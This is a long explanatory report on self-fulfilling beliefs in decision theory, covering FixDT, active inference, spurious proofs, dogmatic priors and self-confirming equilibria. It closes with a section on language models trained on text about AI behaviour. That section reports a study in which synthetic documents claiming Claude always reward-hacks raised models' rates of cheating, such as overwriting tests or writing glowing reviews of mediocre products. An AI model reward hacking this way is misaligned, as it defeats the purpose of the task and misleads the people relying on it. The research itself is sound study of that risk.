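*On decision-prediction fixed points* reaches much the same conclusion by considering self-knowledge. If an agent models her own thinking well enough to predict what she will do, her prediction goes through the same steps as her decision. Conversely, her decision correctly predicts her next action, unless she suffers from weakness of will. The smoker from the bakery founder's case shows how much that exception can matter.

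An agent's credences can also seem to move another agent's action. Suppose a robot thinks that its twin will cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma exactly when the robot does. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both fixed points, but cooperation gives the robot a payoff of 3 instead of 1, so it cooperates. If its twin reasons the same way, both are right. Demski thinks this is little better than evidential decision theory, because nobody has shown that agents would learn such beliefs. DUPOC, by comparison, could use its opponent's code to prove that the opponent will cooperate.

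### Which fixed points the robot can learn

So far the robot has known how its motor works. If programmers have to supply that knowledge, they may as well supply a list of actions, so Demski wants the robot to discover what it controls. This is harder than fitting a curve to data, because the robot sees only whether the motor ran, not the probability that it would run, and it can try only credences it already believes are fixed points.

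How well the robot learns depends on how its credence is wired to the motor. Let x be the robot's credence that the motor will run. An *amplifying* motor runs with probability 1/2 + (1/2)·∛(2x − 1), a *copying* motor with probability x, and a *damping* motor with probability 1/2 + (1/2)(2x − 1)³.

| Robot's credence | Amplifying motor | Copying motor | Damping motor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
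| 0.1 | 0.036 | 0.1 | 0.244 |
| 0.4 | 0.208 | 0.4 | 0.496 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.792 | 0.6 | 0.504 |
| 0.9 | 0.964 | 0.9 | 0.756 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Credences of 0, 0.5 and 1 are accurate with all three motors. The amplifying motor makes 0 and 1 attracting and 0.5 repelling, and the damping motor does the reverse. With the copying motor, every credence is accurate, and none attracts or repels.

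The robot learns by spreading weight over several hypotheses about its map. When the motor runs, hypotheses that pull the credence up gain weight and those that pull it down lose it. When the motor stays off, the reverse happens. Suppose the motor amplifies. At a credence of 0.98, it runs about 99.3% of the time, so hypotheses that pull the credence toward 1 gain weight on average. At 0.51, it runs about 64% of the time, so a hypothesis that pulls the credence back toward 0.5 loses weight on average. Experience therefore confirms the attracting points and counts against the repelling one.

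With a damping motor, a credence of 0.98 makes the motor run only about 94% of the time, so hypotheses that pull toward 1 lose weight. The robot drifts to 0.5 and runs its motor half the time, even if its battery is nearly empty and certainty would have made the motor run every time. An attracting fixed point can be terrible and a repelling one wonderful, as Demski warns. The copying motor teaches the robot nothing on average, because the chance always equals the credence. (A false hypothesis can also escape correction by ruling out the good fixed point before the robot tries it, which the next case takes up.)

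Readers of the post disagreed about how serious this is. One argued that if doing a handstand under a full moon with a burning banknote between your toes created utopia, nobody would ever find out, and we wouldn't blame a theory of learning for that. Demski accepted the comparison and said the difficulty may just be how things are. The reader who made it also proposed a way to search for repelling points. If the chance is below the credence on one side of a region and above it on the other, a fixed point must lie in between, and the agent can approach it by reversing its usual corrections.

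Demski answered that a hypothesis that keeps the agent at a repelling point makes no reliable profit there, so its weight fluctuates and eventually runs out. A hypothesis about an attracting point can profit even when it is only roughly right. The reader replied that rival hypotheses that rule out the fixed point would make wrong predictions there and lose weight. Neither gave a full proof, and Demski presents his whole argument about learning as a sketch.

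### Finding the switch it controls

A reviewer of *FixDT* gives an example in which the learning seems to work. A robot watches two switches, A and B, each up or down at every step. It controls one through an amplifying motor, while the other follows a fair coin. It doesn't know which one it controls, so it starts with a weight of 1/2 on each. Suppose it wants both switches up.

Let w be the robot's current weight on "I control A". Its credence a that A will be up has to satisfy

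a = w·f(a) + (1 − w)/2,

where f is the amplifying curve. Writing u for 2a − 1 turns this into u = w·∛u, whose solutions are 0 and ±w^(3/2). The robot takes the highest, so a = 1/2 + (1/2)w^(3/2). The formula for B has 1 − w in place of w. At the start, the robot's credence is 0.677 for each switch.

Suppose the robot controls A. Its credence of 0.677 gives A a 0.854 chance of being up, while B's chance stays at 0.5. The probability that A comes up and B comes down is 0.854 × 0.5 = 0.427 if the robot controls A, and 0.5 × 0.146 = 0.073 if it controls B. Seeing that result therefore raises its weight on controlling A to 0.854. The table follows a robot that sees the same result three times in a row.

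| Times A was up and B down | Weight on "I control A" | Credence that A will be up | Actual chance that A will be up | Credence that B will be up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.677 | 0.854 | 0.677 |
| 1 | 0.854 | 0.894 | 0.962 | 0.528 |
| 2 | 0.948 | 0.961 | 0.987 | 0.506 |
| 3 | 0.979 | 0.984 | 0.995 | 0.502 |

The robot gains control of A and stops expecting anything special from B, without being told that A is an action and B an observation.

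The robot could have got stuck at the start, because a credence of 0.5 in each switch is also a fixed point. There, both hypotheses predict two fair coins, so the robot could not learn from any result which switch it controls. It leaves 0.5 only because it prefers the higher fixed point. With a damping motor, the equation becomes u = w·u³, and as long as the robot has any doubt about A, the only solution in range is u = 0. With no higher fixed point to prefer, it predicts fair coins forever, although it could control one of the switches completely.

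The reviewer concludes that an agent can learn what it controls if it chooses only among attracting fixed points, and doesn't see what is so bad about that restriction. The restriction is harmless for a robot with an amplifying motor. But builders don't design most of the things that respond to a person's beliefs, and the shapes of the football team's curve and the bank's curve were already fixed.

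### Predicting success

Demski looks for help in *active inference*, a theory developed mainly by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, in which an agent acts by predicting its own behaviour and making the prediction come true. *Priors and proprioceptive predictions* (Parr, Ramstead and Friston, 2025) applies the theory to bodily movement. To bend an arm, the brain predicts what the muscles and joints will feel like when the arm is bent. Reflexes in the spinal cord and brainstem then correct the difference between the predicted and actual sensations by bending the arm. According to *Predictions not commands*, cells in the spinal cord compare the prediction with signals from the muscles, and any mismatch activates the nerves that move those muscles. The brain usually changes its prediction when the eyes pick up something unexpected, but when we move, the body changes position to fit the prediction.

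This explains how a prediction might move an arm, but not why the brain predicts useful movements. According to active inference, it does so because its predictions are biased toward success. An ordinary learning system gets a reward function that scores each outcome. *Active inference* (2019), a comparison of the two approaches, explains that active inference replaces the reward function with prior beliefs about preferred outcomes. *Active Inference and Human–Computer Interaction* (2024) quotes a summary in which the agent assumes it achieved its goals and infers what it most probably did.

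The robot can ask how likely it is that its motor ran, given that it reached its charger. Suppose it reaches the charger with probability 0.9 if the motor runs and 0.1 if the motor doesn't (somebody may carry it there), and its credence in the motor running is 0.5. The answer is then 0.45/0.5 = 0.9. If it adopts 0.9 as its prediction and repeats the calculation, it gets 0.988 and then 0.999. Even a robot that starts at 0.01 goes to 0.083, 0.45 and then 0.88. Assuming success makes 1 attracting and 0 repelling, so the robot stays at 0 only if it starts exactly there.

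The same question can mislead a robot about the world outside it. If the route crosses thin ice, a robot that supposes it reached the charger will also think it more likely that the ice held. Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020), in *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference*, describe this danger for a related method, *control as inference*. Unless the method holds fixed the agent's model of how the world responds, the agent plans as though it could change the world at will to avoid bad outcomes, and so takes too many risks.

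Control as inference normally keeps that model unbiased. It adds a separate variable for whether each step was optimal, and works out what the agent would do if every step were. Active inference has no separate variable, so its model of the world itself predicts that the agent will get what it wants. Millidge and colleagues find that this makes it somewhat less flexible. In return, the agent values plans partly by how much it expects to learn from them, whereas control as inference explores only at random. A robot with this extra motive would have a reason to move away from the uninformative credences of 0.5 for its two switches, even if it didn't care which way the switches pointed. *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* (2026) treats the two methods as different ways of implementing one symmetry between beliefs and preferences.

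### Biasing the motor or the report

Demski considers two ways to borrow the idea. In the first, the builders make the motor shift the robot's credences toward success and act on the result. Good actions would then be attracting, and the robot could learn them. Demski objects that the motor would need information about which actions lead to success. The more it corrects the robot, the more of the decision it makes. At the extreme, it picks the best action given the robot's beliefs, which is classical decision theory carried out in the motor.

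A small correction would meet part of this objection. Suppose the motor's information is so poor that it puts the robot's chance of success at 0.51 if the motor runs and 0.49 if it doesn't. If the credence is shifted by the same calculation as before, 1 is still attracting, but the credence approaches it slowly. A robot that starts at 0.5 needs 115 corrections to reach 0.99. The robot could then do nearly all the deciding, although the motor would still need information about which direction leads to success.

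The other way is to bias the credences themselves. Demski compares this to the news network's executives telling reporters to cut 10% from every forecast of bank runs. The lowered figures no longer match how often banks fail, so he asks why anyone should still call them probabilities. Viewers can also notice the habit and add the 10% back. Whether a bias works depends on what the world reacts to. A motor wired to a number in the robot's memory will follow that number even if inflated, but a colleague who knows the robot always exaggerates will correct for it.

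### Beliefs as a web

In June 2026, the AI researcher Richard Ngo combined these ideas in an informal model he calls *belief webs*. Each belief in a web roughly fits the beliefs near it, but the whole web may be inconsistent. In this model, actions are beliefs that come true because something detects them and makes them true. For example, the nervous system might detect the belief "I will move my arm" and then move the arm.

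On this model, concluding that exercise would be best for her is not enough to make a person exercise. She must also expect to do it, and that depends on whether she thinks of herself as someone who acts on good ideas. Ngo uses this to explain procrastination, and also why a former alcoholic may work so hard to build an identity as a sober person. The identity raises his expectation of staying sober, which helps keep him sober. Procrastination and this effort are both hard to explain in the standard picture, where a rational agent does whatever it judges best.

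In Ngo's account, goals are beliefs too, and here he departs from active inference as he understands it. Suppose a runner thinks she has a 0.36 chance of winning next month's race if she trains and 0.04 if she doesn't. Her credence that she will train is 0.25, so her credence in winning is 0.25 × 0.36 + 0.75 × 0.04 = 0.12. She expresses her goal by raising her credence in winning to 0.28. If she keeps the two conditional chances fixed, her credence in training has to rise to 0.75, because 0.75 × 0.36 + 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.28. Because that credence is self-fulfilling, she is now three times as likely to train.

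But if she wants to win, she should train for certain. She stops at 0.75 only because she happened to pick a target of 0.28. A target above 0.36 is worse, since no credence in training can match it. To believe she has a 0.5 chance of winning, she would have to exaggerate her chances in some other way, perhaps by overrating how much training helps her.

Even the modest target does harm if she reaches it by changing the wrong beliefs. Suppose she treats the higher credence as a tip about the result and does a standard Bayesian update on it. Her credence that she will train rises only to 0.34, while her estimate of her chance of winning if she trains jumps from 0.36 to 0.62. The update mostly makes her more optimistic about training, and she trains little more than before.

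Ngo therefore replaces the fixed target with a *drive*, a gentle upward force on her credence in winning. Her estimates of her chance of winning with training (0.36) and without it (0.04) hardly move, because they are *anchored* by evidence of how often trained and untrained runners win. Nothing anchors her credence in training, because whatever she believes about that comes true, so even a weak drive can push it close to 1. Suppose the drive shifts an anchored estimate in proportion to its strength, and is strong enough to raise her estimate for a trained runner by 0.01. She will train, and she will believe her chance of winning is 0.37 when it is 0.36. With a drive one-tenth as strong, she still trains, and her error is 0.001. Ngo suggests defining a fully rational agent as the limit as the strength of the drives approaches zero.

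Ngo's criticism doesn't apply equally to every version of active inference, and he says he is confused about the full theory. In the formula that Millidge and colleagues analyse, the agent works out what to expect from each plan, then scores the plan by how well those expectations match its preferences. If we ignore what the runner might learn, she trains with probability 0.67 when her preferences give winning a probability of 0.9, and with probability 0.90 when they give it 0.999. Preferring an impossibly high chance of winning doesn't change her estimate that training gives her a 0.36 chance. But she still isn't certain to train, so his first complaint still holds.

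With drives, a belief web moves only gradually, so it may get stuck in a poor equilibrium. A FixDT agent avoids this by comparing all its fixed points and going straight to the best one. Ngo dislikes this approach because the agent has to find every fixed point first, and because picking the best option brings back the five-and-ten problem, which is covered in the next case.

Suppose the football team's players are sure of losing, and a drive adds 0.05 to their credence in winning at every correction. Their credence settles at about 0.06, where doubt lowers it as fast as the drive raises it. It escapes this level only if the drive adds more than about 0.096 each time, and then it rises all the way to certainty. A small drive keeps an agent's beliefs close to the truth, but here it leaves the team losing. Ngo tentatively suggests letting the agent explore a hypothetical without interference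 from its current beliefs, and gradually shift credence toward it. He hasn't worked out how an agent could do that. He also doesn't know whether an agent that believes "if I believe X, then X will happen" needs further beliefs about that belief, which might call for something like Löb's theorem.

### Whether a chosen belief is still a belief

Antill would object that nobody can answer "Will the motor run?" by working out which answer would be more useful, but the robot's question has no answer until the robot settles on one. Ismael made the same observation about a woman deciding what to do. Picking the fixed point is a decision, and calling it a discovery about the motor would be misleading.

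The robot's resulting credence passes the usual tests for a belief. It matches how often the motor runs, and the robot can safely plan on it. An observer who knew the wiring and what the robot had settled on would have the same credence. FixDT also gives the right verdict on Friedrich, since expecting a fine day is a better fixed point than expecting a terrible one. Antill's appeal to what would be best if true leads to similar conclusions, but FixDT adds the condition that the belief must be accurate once held. The climber may therefore have a credence of 0.9 that his leap will succeed, but not of 1.

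Biased credences fail the observer's test because someone who knew everything the runner knows would put her chance at 0.36, not 0.37, although the gap disappears when the drive does. A runner whose preferences "predict" victory with probability 0.999 doesn't come close to believing she will win, since she wouldn't bet at those odds. Her attitude is closer to what Salamon calls believing in something, and calling it a prior belief hides the difference.

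Even FixDT works only if the agent doesn't choose all its beliefs for their results. The robot chooses its credences using its map, which is its beliefs about what those credences do, so it has to get the map from evidence. If it could also adopt whichever map had the best fixed point, the epistemic constraint would exclude nothing.

The world can also respond to that kind of belief. A smoker who thinks his expectations don't affect whether he quits may not bother to build them up, and then they won't affect it. His map now has its own response function, with fixed points, and he would need another map to choose among them. Demski lists this regress among the problems he hasn't solved.

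## The option never tried: why these beliefs resist falsification

The robot has to learn from evidence what effects its credences have, but evidence can fail to correct its mistakes in two ways. A belief can produce the data that support it, or it can keep the robot from running the test that would refute it.

### A belief that produces its own evidence

Suppose a basketball player makes 90% of her free throws, and her credence before each throw is 0.9. One explanation is that she succeeds 90% of the time whatever she believes, which is a flat response function, f(p) = 0.9. Another is that she succeeds as often as she expects to, which is f(p) = p, like the robot's copying motor. While her credence stays at 0.9, both explanations imply a 90% chance of success on every throw, so she can't learn which is right however many throws she takes.

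A throw at a different credence would give her evidence about which explanation is right. At a credence of 0.2, a miss has a probability of 0.1 under the flat explanation and 0.8 under "as often as I expect to", so one miss would favour the second by 8 to 1.

| Credence before the throw | A miss favours "as often as I expect to" by | A success favours "whatever I believe" by |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
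| 0.8 | 2 to 1 | 1.1 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 5 to 1 | 1.8 to 1 |
| 0.2 | 8 to 1 | 4.5 to 1 |

She would have difficulty coming to expect 0.2. If she gives "as often as I expect to" a weight of w, and her credence in success is p, then she should put the chance of a successful throw at 0.9(1 − w) + wp. Unless w is exactly 1, this equals p only when p is 0.9. She would have to be certain that her success follows her expectations before she could accurately expect 0.2, and by then she would have no reason to run the test. Not knowing may also lead her to miss throws, because if her success does follow her expectations, she could make every throw by being sure that she will.

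Pretending to doubt herself wouldn't help, since it would leave her credence unchanged. She also can't read her credence precisely. If she takes it to be 0.2 when it is really 0.6, a miss favours the hypothesis "as often as I expect to" by only 4 to 1. If she waits for a day when her confidence happens to be low, she may draw the wrong conclusion. A sore wrist, for example, would lower both her confidence and her accuracy, and make it look as though one had caused the other.

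### Five dollars or ten

In the *five-and-ten problem*, an agent can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill and cares only about the money. *Embedded Agency* describes an agent that gets this wrong even though it knows its own source code and the world's. The world program pays out whatever the agent takes. The agent spends a long time searching for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the five I get x, and if I take the ten I get y". If it finds one in which x is larger than y, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten.

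The search succeeds given enough time, though one would expect it to fail. Let P be "if the agent takes the five, it gets 5, and if it takes the ten, it gets 0".

1. Suppose P has a proof. The agent will find it, and because 5 is more than 0, it will take the five.
2. P is then true. Its first half holds because the agent takes the five and gets 5. Its second half holds because the agent doesn't take the ten, and a false "if" makes the whole statement true.
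3. The agent can verify steps 1 and 2 from the source code, so it can prove "if P is provable, then P".
4. By Löb's theorem, P is provable. The agent finds a proof and takes the five.

Step 3 shows only that a proof of P would make P true, and without Löb's theorem the argument would stop there. The theorem shows that such a proof exists, just as it showed that Smullyan's patient would believe in the cure.

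Demski and Garrabrant call this a *spurious proof*, although its logic contains no mistake. P is true as logicians use "if", but the agent treats it as a guide to what would happen if it took the ten. As a guide it is false, because the ten would pay 10. Proving P leads the agent not to take the ten, which makes P true in the logician's sense and keeps the agent from finding out what the ten would pay. More time to think only makes the agent more likely to find the proof.

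The agent could instead look for short proofs first and act on the first full comparison it finds. In a world this simple, it would take the ten, because the honest proof is very short. But *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, a forum post on a related decision procedure, shows that this can fail if the world program does a long calculation before paying out the larger sum. The honest proof then has to work through the calculation, which makes it longer, while the spurious proof skips that part of the program and stays short.

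Some uncertainty about its own behaviour doesn't reliably help the agent either. An agent that is certain to take the five can't work out the expected value of the ten in the usual way, because the formula divides by the probability of taking the ten, which is zero. If that probability is small but not zero, the formula works but may give an absurd answer. *Embedded Agency* describes an agent that almost always goes left and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects going right to end badly, because a damaged agent would do many other foolish things, so it keeps going left.

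People can make equally odd predictions about what they would never do. Someone about to take the ten might say she would have to be blind to take the five. The prediction does no harm, because she still takes the ten.

### Bets that nobody has to pay

A betting market can produce the same mistake without any proofs. In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, Garrabrant considers an agent that uses a logical inductor's prices to estimate how much it would get from taking each bill, then takes the bill with the higher estimate. Traders set each bill's estimate through conditional bets, which are refunded if the agent doesn't take that bill.

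Suppose one trader starts with most of the money and bets that the five would pay 5 and the ten would pay almost nothing. The agent takes the five. The trader's bets on the five were accurate, and it gets back its stake on the ten, so it has lost nothing and can make the same bets the next day.

People could use this trick on purpose. *Futarchy* is a proposed form of government that chooses policies by letting people bet on their results. A town might use such a market to choose a site for its library. A homeowner who doesn't want it by the harbour could bet heavily that a harbour library would have few visitors. If nobody can afford to bet enough against her, the town builds elsewhere and she gets her money back.

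Demski found a similar weakness in *FixDT*. Suppose the robot with the amplifying motor, for which credences of 0 and 1 are both accurate and attracting, wants the motor on. It has two hypotheses about its map. One is correct, and the other halves every credence, so 1 becomes 0.5 and 0 stays at 0.

If this dragging hypothesis has a weight of 0.3, the combined map's highest fixed point is about 0.73. The robot adopts that value, and the motor then runs 89% of the time. Under the dragging hypothesis, the motor had only a 36% chance of running, so the first time it runs, the hypothesis's weight falls by half.

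If the dragging hypothesis starts with a weight above 0.4, the combined map has only one fixed point, 0. The robot is sure that the motor will stay off, and it does. Both hypotheses predicted this, so their weights don't change and the robot stays at 0 forever. The dragging hypothesis is wrong only about credences that the robot never holds, so nothing the robot observes can count against it, as with the homeowner's belief.

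### The fear of hell

An agent can get stuck even if it gives some credence to every computable environment. Leike and Hutter (2015) show this for AIXI in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*.

Leike and Hutter start with any computable *policy*, a rule for what to do in each situation, however poor. They then describe a world that seems ordinary while the agent follows the policy, but sends the agent to "hell", meaning zero reward forever, as soon as it does anything else. They give this world most of the agent's initial credence and spread the rest over the usual mixture of all environments. They call the result a *dogmatic prior*. While the agent follows the policy, this world and the rest of the mixture give identical predictions, so no observation ever changes this world's share of the credence.

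Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the agent gives the threatening world a probability of 0.99. Leaving the policy is then worth at most 0.01, even if the agent would get the maximum reward in every other world. If the policy is to play a slot machine that pays 0.02 on average, the agent will keep playing it, even though the next machine pays 0.9. It will try something else only if it expects less than 0.01 from following the policy.

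Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), gives a case where such a prior makes AIXI predict only a third of the bits in a sequence correctly, which is worse than random guessing. An agent with a very short horizon is immune, because the threatened hell lies beyond that horizon.

This agent has the grain of truth that the theory of embedded agents requires, and its predictions become accurate, but only for the policy it follows. Leike and Hutter note that for a system that just predicts a sequence, a different universal prior adds only a limited number of errors. But an agent's choices determine what it sees, so its initial bias can last forever.

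Leike and Hutter designed these priors to make an agent act badly, and they don't claim that a real system would start with one. The priors show that an agent can give some credence to every possibility and still fail to learn to act well.

### Equilibria of untested beliefs

Economists say that a group of people in this position is in a *self-confirming equilibrium*, a concept Levine and Fudenberg introduced in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (1993). Each player acts as well as possible given his beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens in the course of play, though they may be wrong about what would happen if someone played differently.

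For example, a clerk may believe that her manager would fire her if she asked for a raise. In fact he would agree. She never asks, so neither of them sees anything that contradicts her belief, however many years they work together.

The more familiar Nash equilibrium requires each player's strategy to be a best reply to what the others would actually do, including in situations that never arise. Levine and Fudenberg claimed that under certain conditions on beliefs, a self-confirming equilibrium leads to the same outcome as some Nash equilibrium. Kamada (2010) disproved this with a counterexample in *Strongly Consistent Self‐Confirming Equilibrium*. So even under those conditions, an economist predicting what people will do may need to account for their untested mistakes.

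Fudenberg and Levine (2008) contrast this trap with the case of a government that wrongly expects a new policy to work, adopts it, and discovers the mistake from the results. The clerk's mistake keeps her from trying anything new, so she sees no evidence against her belief unless she experiments.

People try the options they overrate and learn from the disappointment, but they leave alone the options they underrate, so they don't discover those errors. The program that takes the five, the agent that fears hell and the town that avoids the harbour all underrate something they never try.

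### What a successful prediction proves

So far, agents have fallen into these traps by accident or through someone else's scheming. A learning system could also construct a self-confirming belief. Dusko Pavlovic's course notes, *Thanguage processing* (2024), describe a learning machine called Uriel and a man called Bob, who consults Uriel and acts on what it predicts. Uriel can find a prediction that Bob will make true, in three steps:

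1. Uriel learns a model of itself, which works out what Uriel would predict if it ran a given model on a given input.
2. Uriel learns a second model, of how Bob behaves when he believes the output of a model applied to its own description.
3. Uriel applies the second model to its own description. The result is a model that predicts what Bob will do once he believes that very model.

Gödel's self-referring sentences use a similar device. In this report's terms, Uriel has calculated a fixed point of Bob's response function instead of reaching it by repeated correction.

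According to the notes, related constructions can produce models that absorb all future evidence and explain away any counterexample, as some religions attribute contrary evidence to demons or tests of faith. *From Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem to the completeness of bot beliefs* (Pavlovic and Pavlovic, 2023) goes further, claiming that automated learners are likely to converge to "testable but unfalsifiable theories".

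Making a prediction come true is different from explaining away its failure. Uriel's prediction about Bob is true, and a sceptic could find out why by giving Bob different advice. A model that could explain anything Bob did would be useless for predicting what he would do. The construction also requires Bob to be predictable after he has heard the prediction. If he always did the opposite, no model could be accurate about him, as with the employee and her insecure boss. These ideas are preliminary, according to the notes, and an existence proof doesn't show that ordinary training leads to such models.

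Scientific theories raise the same difficulty when the people they describe believe them. Harel (2026), in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, proposes comparing a theory's predictions from before and after people believed it. He calls a theory self-fulfilling if its predictions were false before and true afterwards, and people's reaction to believing them was enough to make them true. A theory is self-defeating if its predictions were true before and false afterwards, and that reaction was enough to make them false.

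His main example is an economist whose theory predicts wheat prices correctly until he publishes it. Growers then expect a glut and low prices, so they plant less, and the price rises.

| Predictions before people believed the theory | Predictions afterwards | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|
| True | True | People's reactions don't spoil the theory |
| True | False | The theory may be sound but self-defeating |
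| False | True | The theory may owe its success to people's belief in it |
| False | False | The theory was wrong before anyone reacted |

A failed prediction therefore needn't discredit a theory. Decades ago, many scientists expected the snow leopard to die out soon. Their prediction failed because governments and conservation groups took it seriously and responded. In 2017, the International Union for Conservation of Nature stopped classing the snow leopard as endangered.

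A successful prediction needs the same care. Suppose option prices fitted the Black-Scholes-Merton model badly before traders used it and well afterwards. The later fit would be good evidence that traders follow the model, but poor evidence of how people would price options if they had never heard of it. Harel writes that self-fulfilling reactions can only help a forecaster. They do help her to be right, but they also make her success weaker evidence for the theory.

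Harel prefers comparing two periods to asking what would have happened if the theory had stayed secret, because scientists can check the comparison but not the hypothetical. But other things change between two periods, and a drought could also have raised the price of wheat. To attribute the rise to the growers' reaction, the economist has to judge what the price would have been without that reaction, which is the kind of question Harel wanted to avoid. The comparison also needs a period before people held the belief, and the basketball player may not have one.

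Harel also doubts that people's reactions usually change as smoothly as Grunberg and Modigliani's proof requires. In a town of ten voters, a candidate's share can only be a multiple of 10%, and shoppers who would pay $39.99 may refuse to pay $40. The voter example is a less serious objection than it looks, because a forecaster can state the probability of each result, and probabilities can change smoothly even when vote shares can't.

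Two other reactions are harder to deal with. People may respond with an unforeseeable invention, as when a predicted asteroid strike leads an engineer to find a way to prevent it. They may also set out to prove the forecaster wrong. Harel suggests that producers facing a price cap may deliberately cause a shortage to discredit the official whose forecasts justify the cap, though he grants this would be hard to verify. In both cases, a failed prediction is weak evidence of how good the theory was before people reacted to it.

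### Getting the untried option tried

An agent that never tries an option could be forced to try it through *epsilon-exploration*, which means taking a random action a small share of the time, say 1%. The rich trader's bets about the ten are then sometimes settled, and it loses money on them. Garrabrant reports that such an agent learns to take the ten except when exploring. One of his readers asked whether the market could just assume that every action has some chance of happening. Another replied that the trader loses money only if the action actually happens.

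The agent must not be able to predict when it will explore, or it might treat exploration as a separate case and learn nothing about its ordinary choices. An agent that relies on proofs can use the *chicken rule*, which is to take any action it proves it won't take. This blocks the spurious proof, because an agent that proved it wouldn't take the ten would then take it.

An agent that makes 1,000 decisions a day and explores 1% of the time makes about ten of them at random, and one could be disastrous. A less obvious problem with exploration is that an action may have different results when the agent takes it at random. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of someone applying to be a security guard, whose interviewer can judge character perfectly. A single random theft might go unpunished because the interviewer couldn't have foreseen it, but the interviewer would detect a settled willingness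 to steal and reject the applicant.

Garrabrant describes a game in which this difference misleads the agent. Suppose a predictor knows only as much as the agent does, and adds 100 to the agent's payoff if the agent is likely to take the five. An agent that nearly always takes the five gets about 105. When it explores by taking the ten, the predictor hasn't foreseen this, so the agent still receives the bonus, gets about 110, and concludes that the ten is better. Once it regularly takes the ten, it loses the bonus and gets about 10.

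*Thompson sampling* randomises in a more informed way. The agent draws one hypothesis, with probability equal to its credence in it, and acts for a while as if it were true. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* notes that this can mitigate AIXI's failure to learn good behaviour. With the dogmatic prior above, about one draw in a hundred would be a world without the threat. The agent might then try the better slot machine, and its first reward there would show that the threat of hell was false. But if the threat were real, a single trial would ruin the agent forever.

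*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) proposes the most developed remedy, a decision auction. Each hypothesis is a procedure that recommends an option and gives a number, its *promise*, for the reward that will follow. The agent takes the option recommended by the hypothesis with the highest promise. The auction then subtracts the promise from that hypothesis's wealth and adds the actual reward. A hypothesis that promises too much loses wealth every time it is tested, while one whose promises are met can keep winning.

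A pessimistic hypothesis can't block an option in this auction. Suppose taking the five pays 0.5 and taking the ten pays 1. A hypothesis that predicts the ten is worthless can only recommend the five and promise 0.5. A hypothesis that recommends the ten and promises 0.9 outbids it, wins the decision and makes a profit of 0.1 when the ten pays 1. The auction relies on agents testing the options they overrate, and it tests the most optimistic hypothesis first.

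The formal criterion has two parts. In the long run, the agent's estimates must not exceed, on average, the rewards it gets. And if a hypothesis keeps predicting a higher reward than the agent estimates, the agent must keep testing it, and may go on rejecting it only if the hypothesis's accumulated losses on those tests grow without limit. Oesterheld and his co-authors prove that such an agent eventually earns, on average, at least as much as any option that guarantees a given reward. It can also learn to treat remote digits of π as coin tosses if it has no feasible way to predict them.

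The criterion also handles a self-defeating choice. Suppose one option always gives a reward of 0.5, and another gives 1 if the agent's program would choose the first option and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew every logical consequence of its own program would contradict itself, because the option it knew it would choose would always be the worse one. The auction avoids the contradiction because it scores only the option the agent actually chooses. Any hypothesis that recommends the second option and predicts a reward above 0 keeps losing, so the agent learns to choose the first.

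The guarantees apply only in the long run, to an agent that faces many decisions and cares only about the reward from the present one. The agent has to keep testing hypotheses that predict high rewards, so it could follow one that recommends a fatal action before any evidence counts against it. When two such agents play a game, they can settle on any outcome that gives each at least what it could secure alone. They may learn to cooperate or to defect, and the criterion doesn't determine which.

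All three remedies address beliefs that keep an agent from testing them, but they don't help the basketball player. She would have to change her belief to test it, and randomly choosing when to shoot would leave her credence at 0.9, so someone else has to vary it. Her coach could toss a coin before each practice and, if it landed heads, show her a false record that made her doubt herself. Sore wrists would then be equally common on confident and doubtful days. But the coach would have to deceive her, wouldn't know exactly how far her credence had moved, and could do this only until she noticed.

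A newspaper can run this experiment more reliably by randomly erasing some of its bank forecasts before publication, as in Armstrong and O'Rorke's scheme. The difference in outcomes between the erased and published cases shows the effect of publication.

Demski thinks the auction may be the best remedy for untested hypotheses, but he has no specific proposal for adding it to FixDT. One difficulty is that the auction works by having the agent try options it doubts. To try a credence this way, a FixDT agent would have to hold one that is inaccurate according to its own map, which its epistemic constraint forbids.

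## Language models trained on text about AI behaviour

The basketball player couldn't find out whether her success depended on her expectations, because nobody could reliably set her credence. Researchers have more control over a language model, and can change what it learns about AI systems to see whether it then behaves differently.

During *pretraining*, a language model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. Developers then turn it into an assistant through *post-training*, for example by training it on sample conversations or rewarding good answers. Some of the pretraining text is about AI, including novels in which computers turn on their makers and research papers about how AI systems might deceive people. The developers later tell the model that it is an AI.

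In March 2025, Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, warned in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI* that training models on text about AI behaviour could create a self-fulfilling prophecy. He argued that if a powerful model learns to predict a blog post about how powerful models will probably have bad goals, it becomes more likely to adopt bad goals. This effect became known as *self-fulfilling misalignment*, because AI researchers call a model *misaligned* if it pursues aims its developers don't want. Turner has also told the publication Transformer, in *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, that the effect is still "pretty hypothetical".

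### Changing what a model learns about AI

A few weeks before Turner's post, Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic published an early test, *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task, as when a program overwrites the test it should pass. The researchers used an AI model to write two sets of fake documents about Claude, Anthropic's model. One set claimed that Claude always hacks when it gets the chance, and the other that it never does. Neither set contained examples of hacking.

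The researchers trained several pretrained models on either the "always" documents or the "never" documents, then gave them tasks that encouraged cheating, such as writing a glowing review of a mediocre phone. The largest model cheated 4.7% of the time before this training, 9.1% after the "always" documents and 3.5% after the "never" documents. For a separate model, Haiku, the figures were 4.1%, 7.2% and 2.9%. Two of the other models each responded to only one of the sets.

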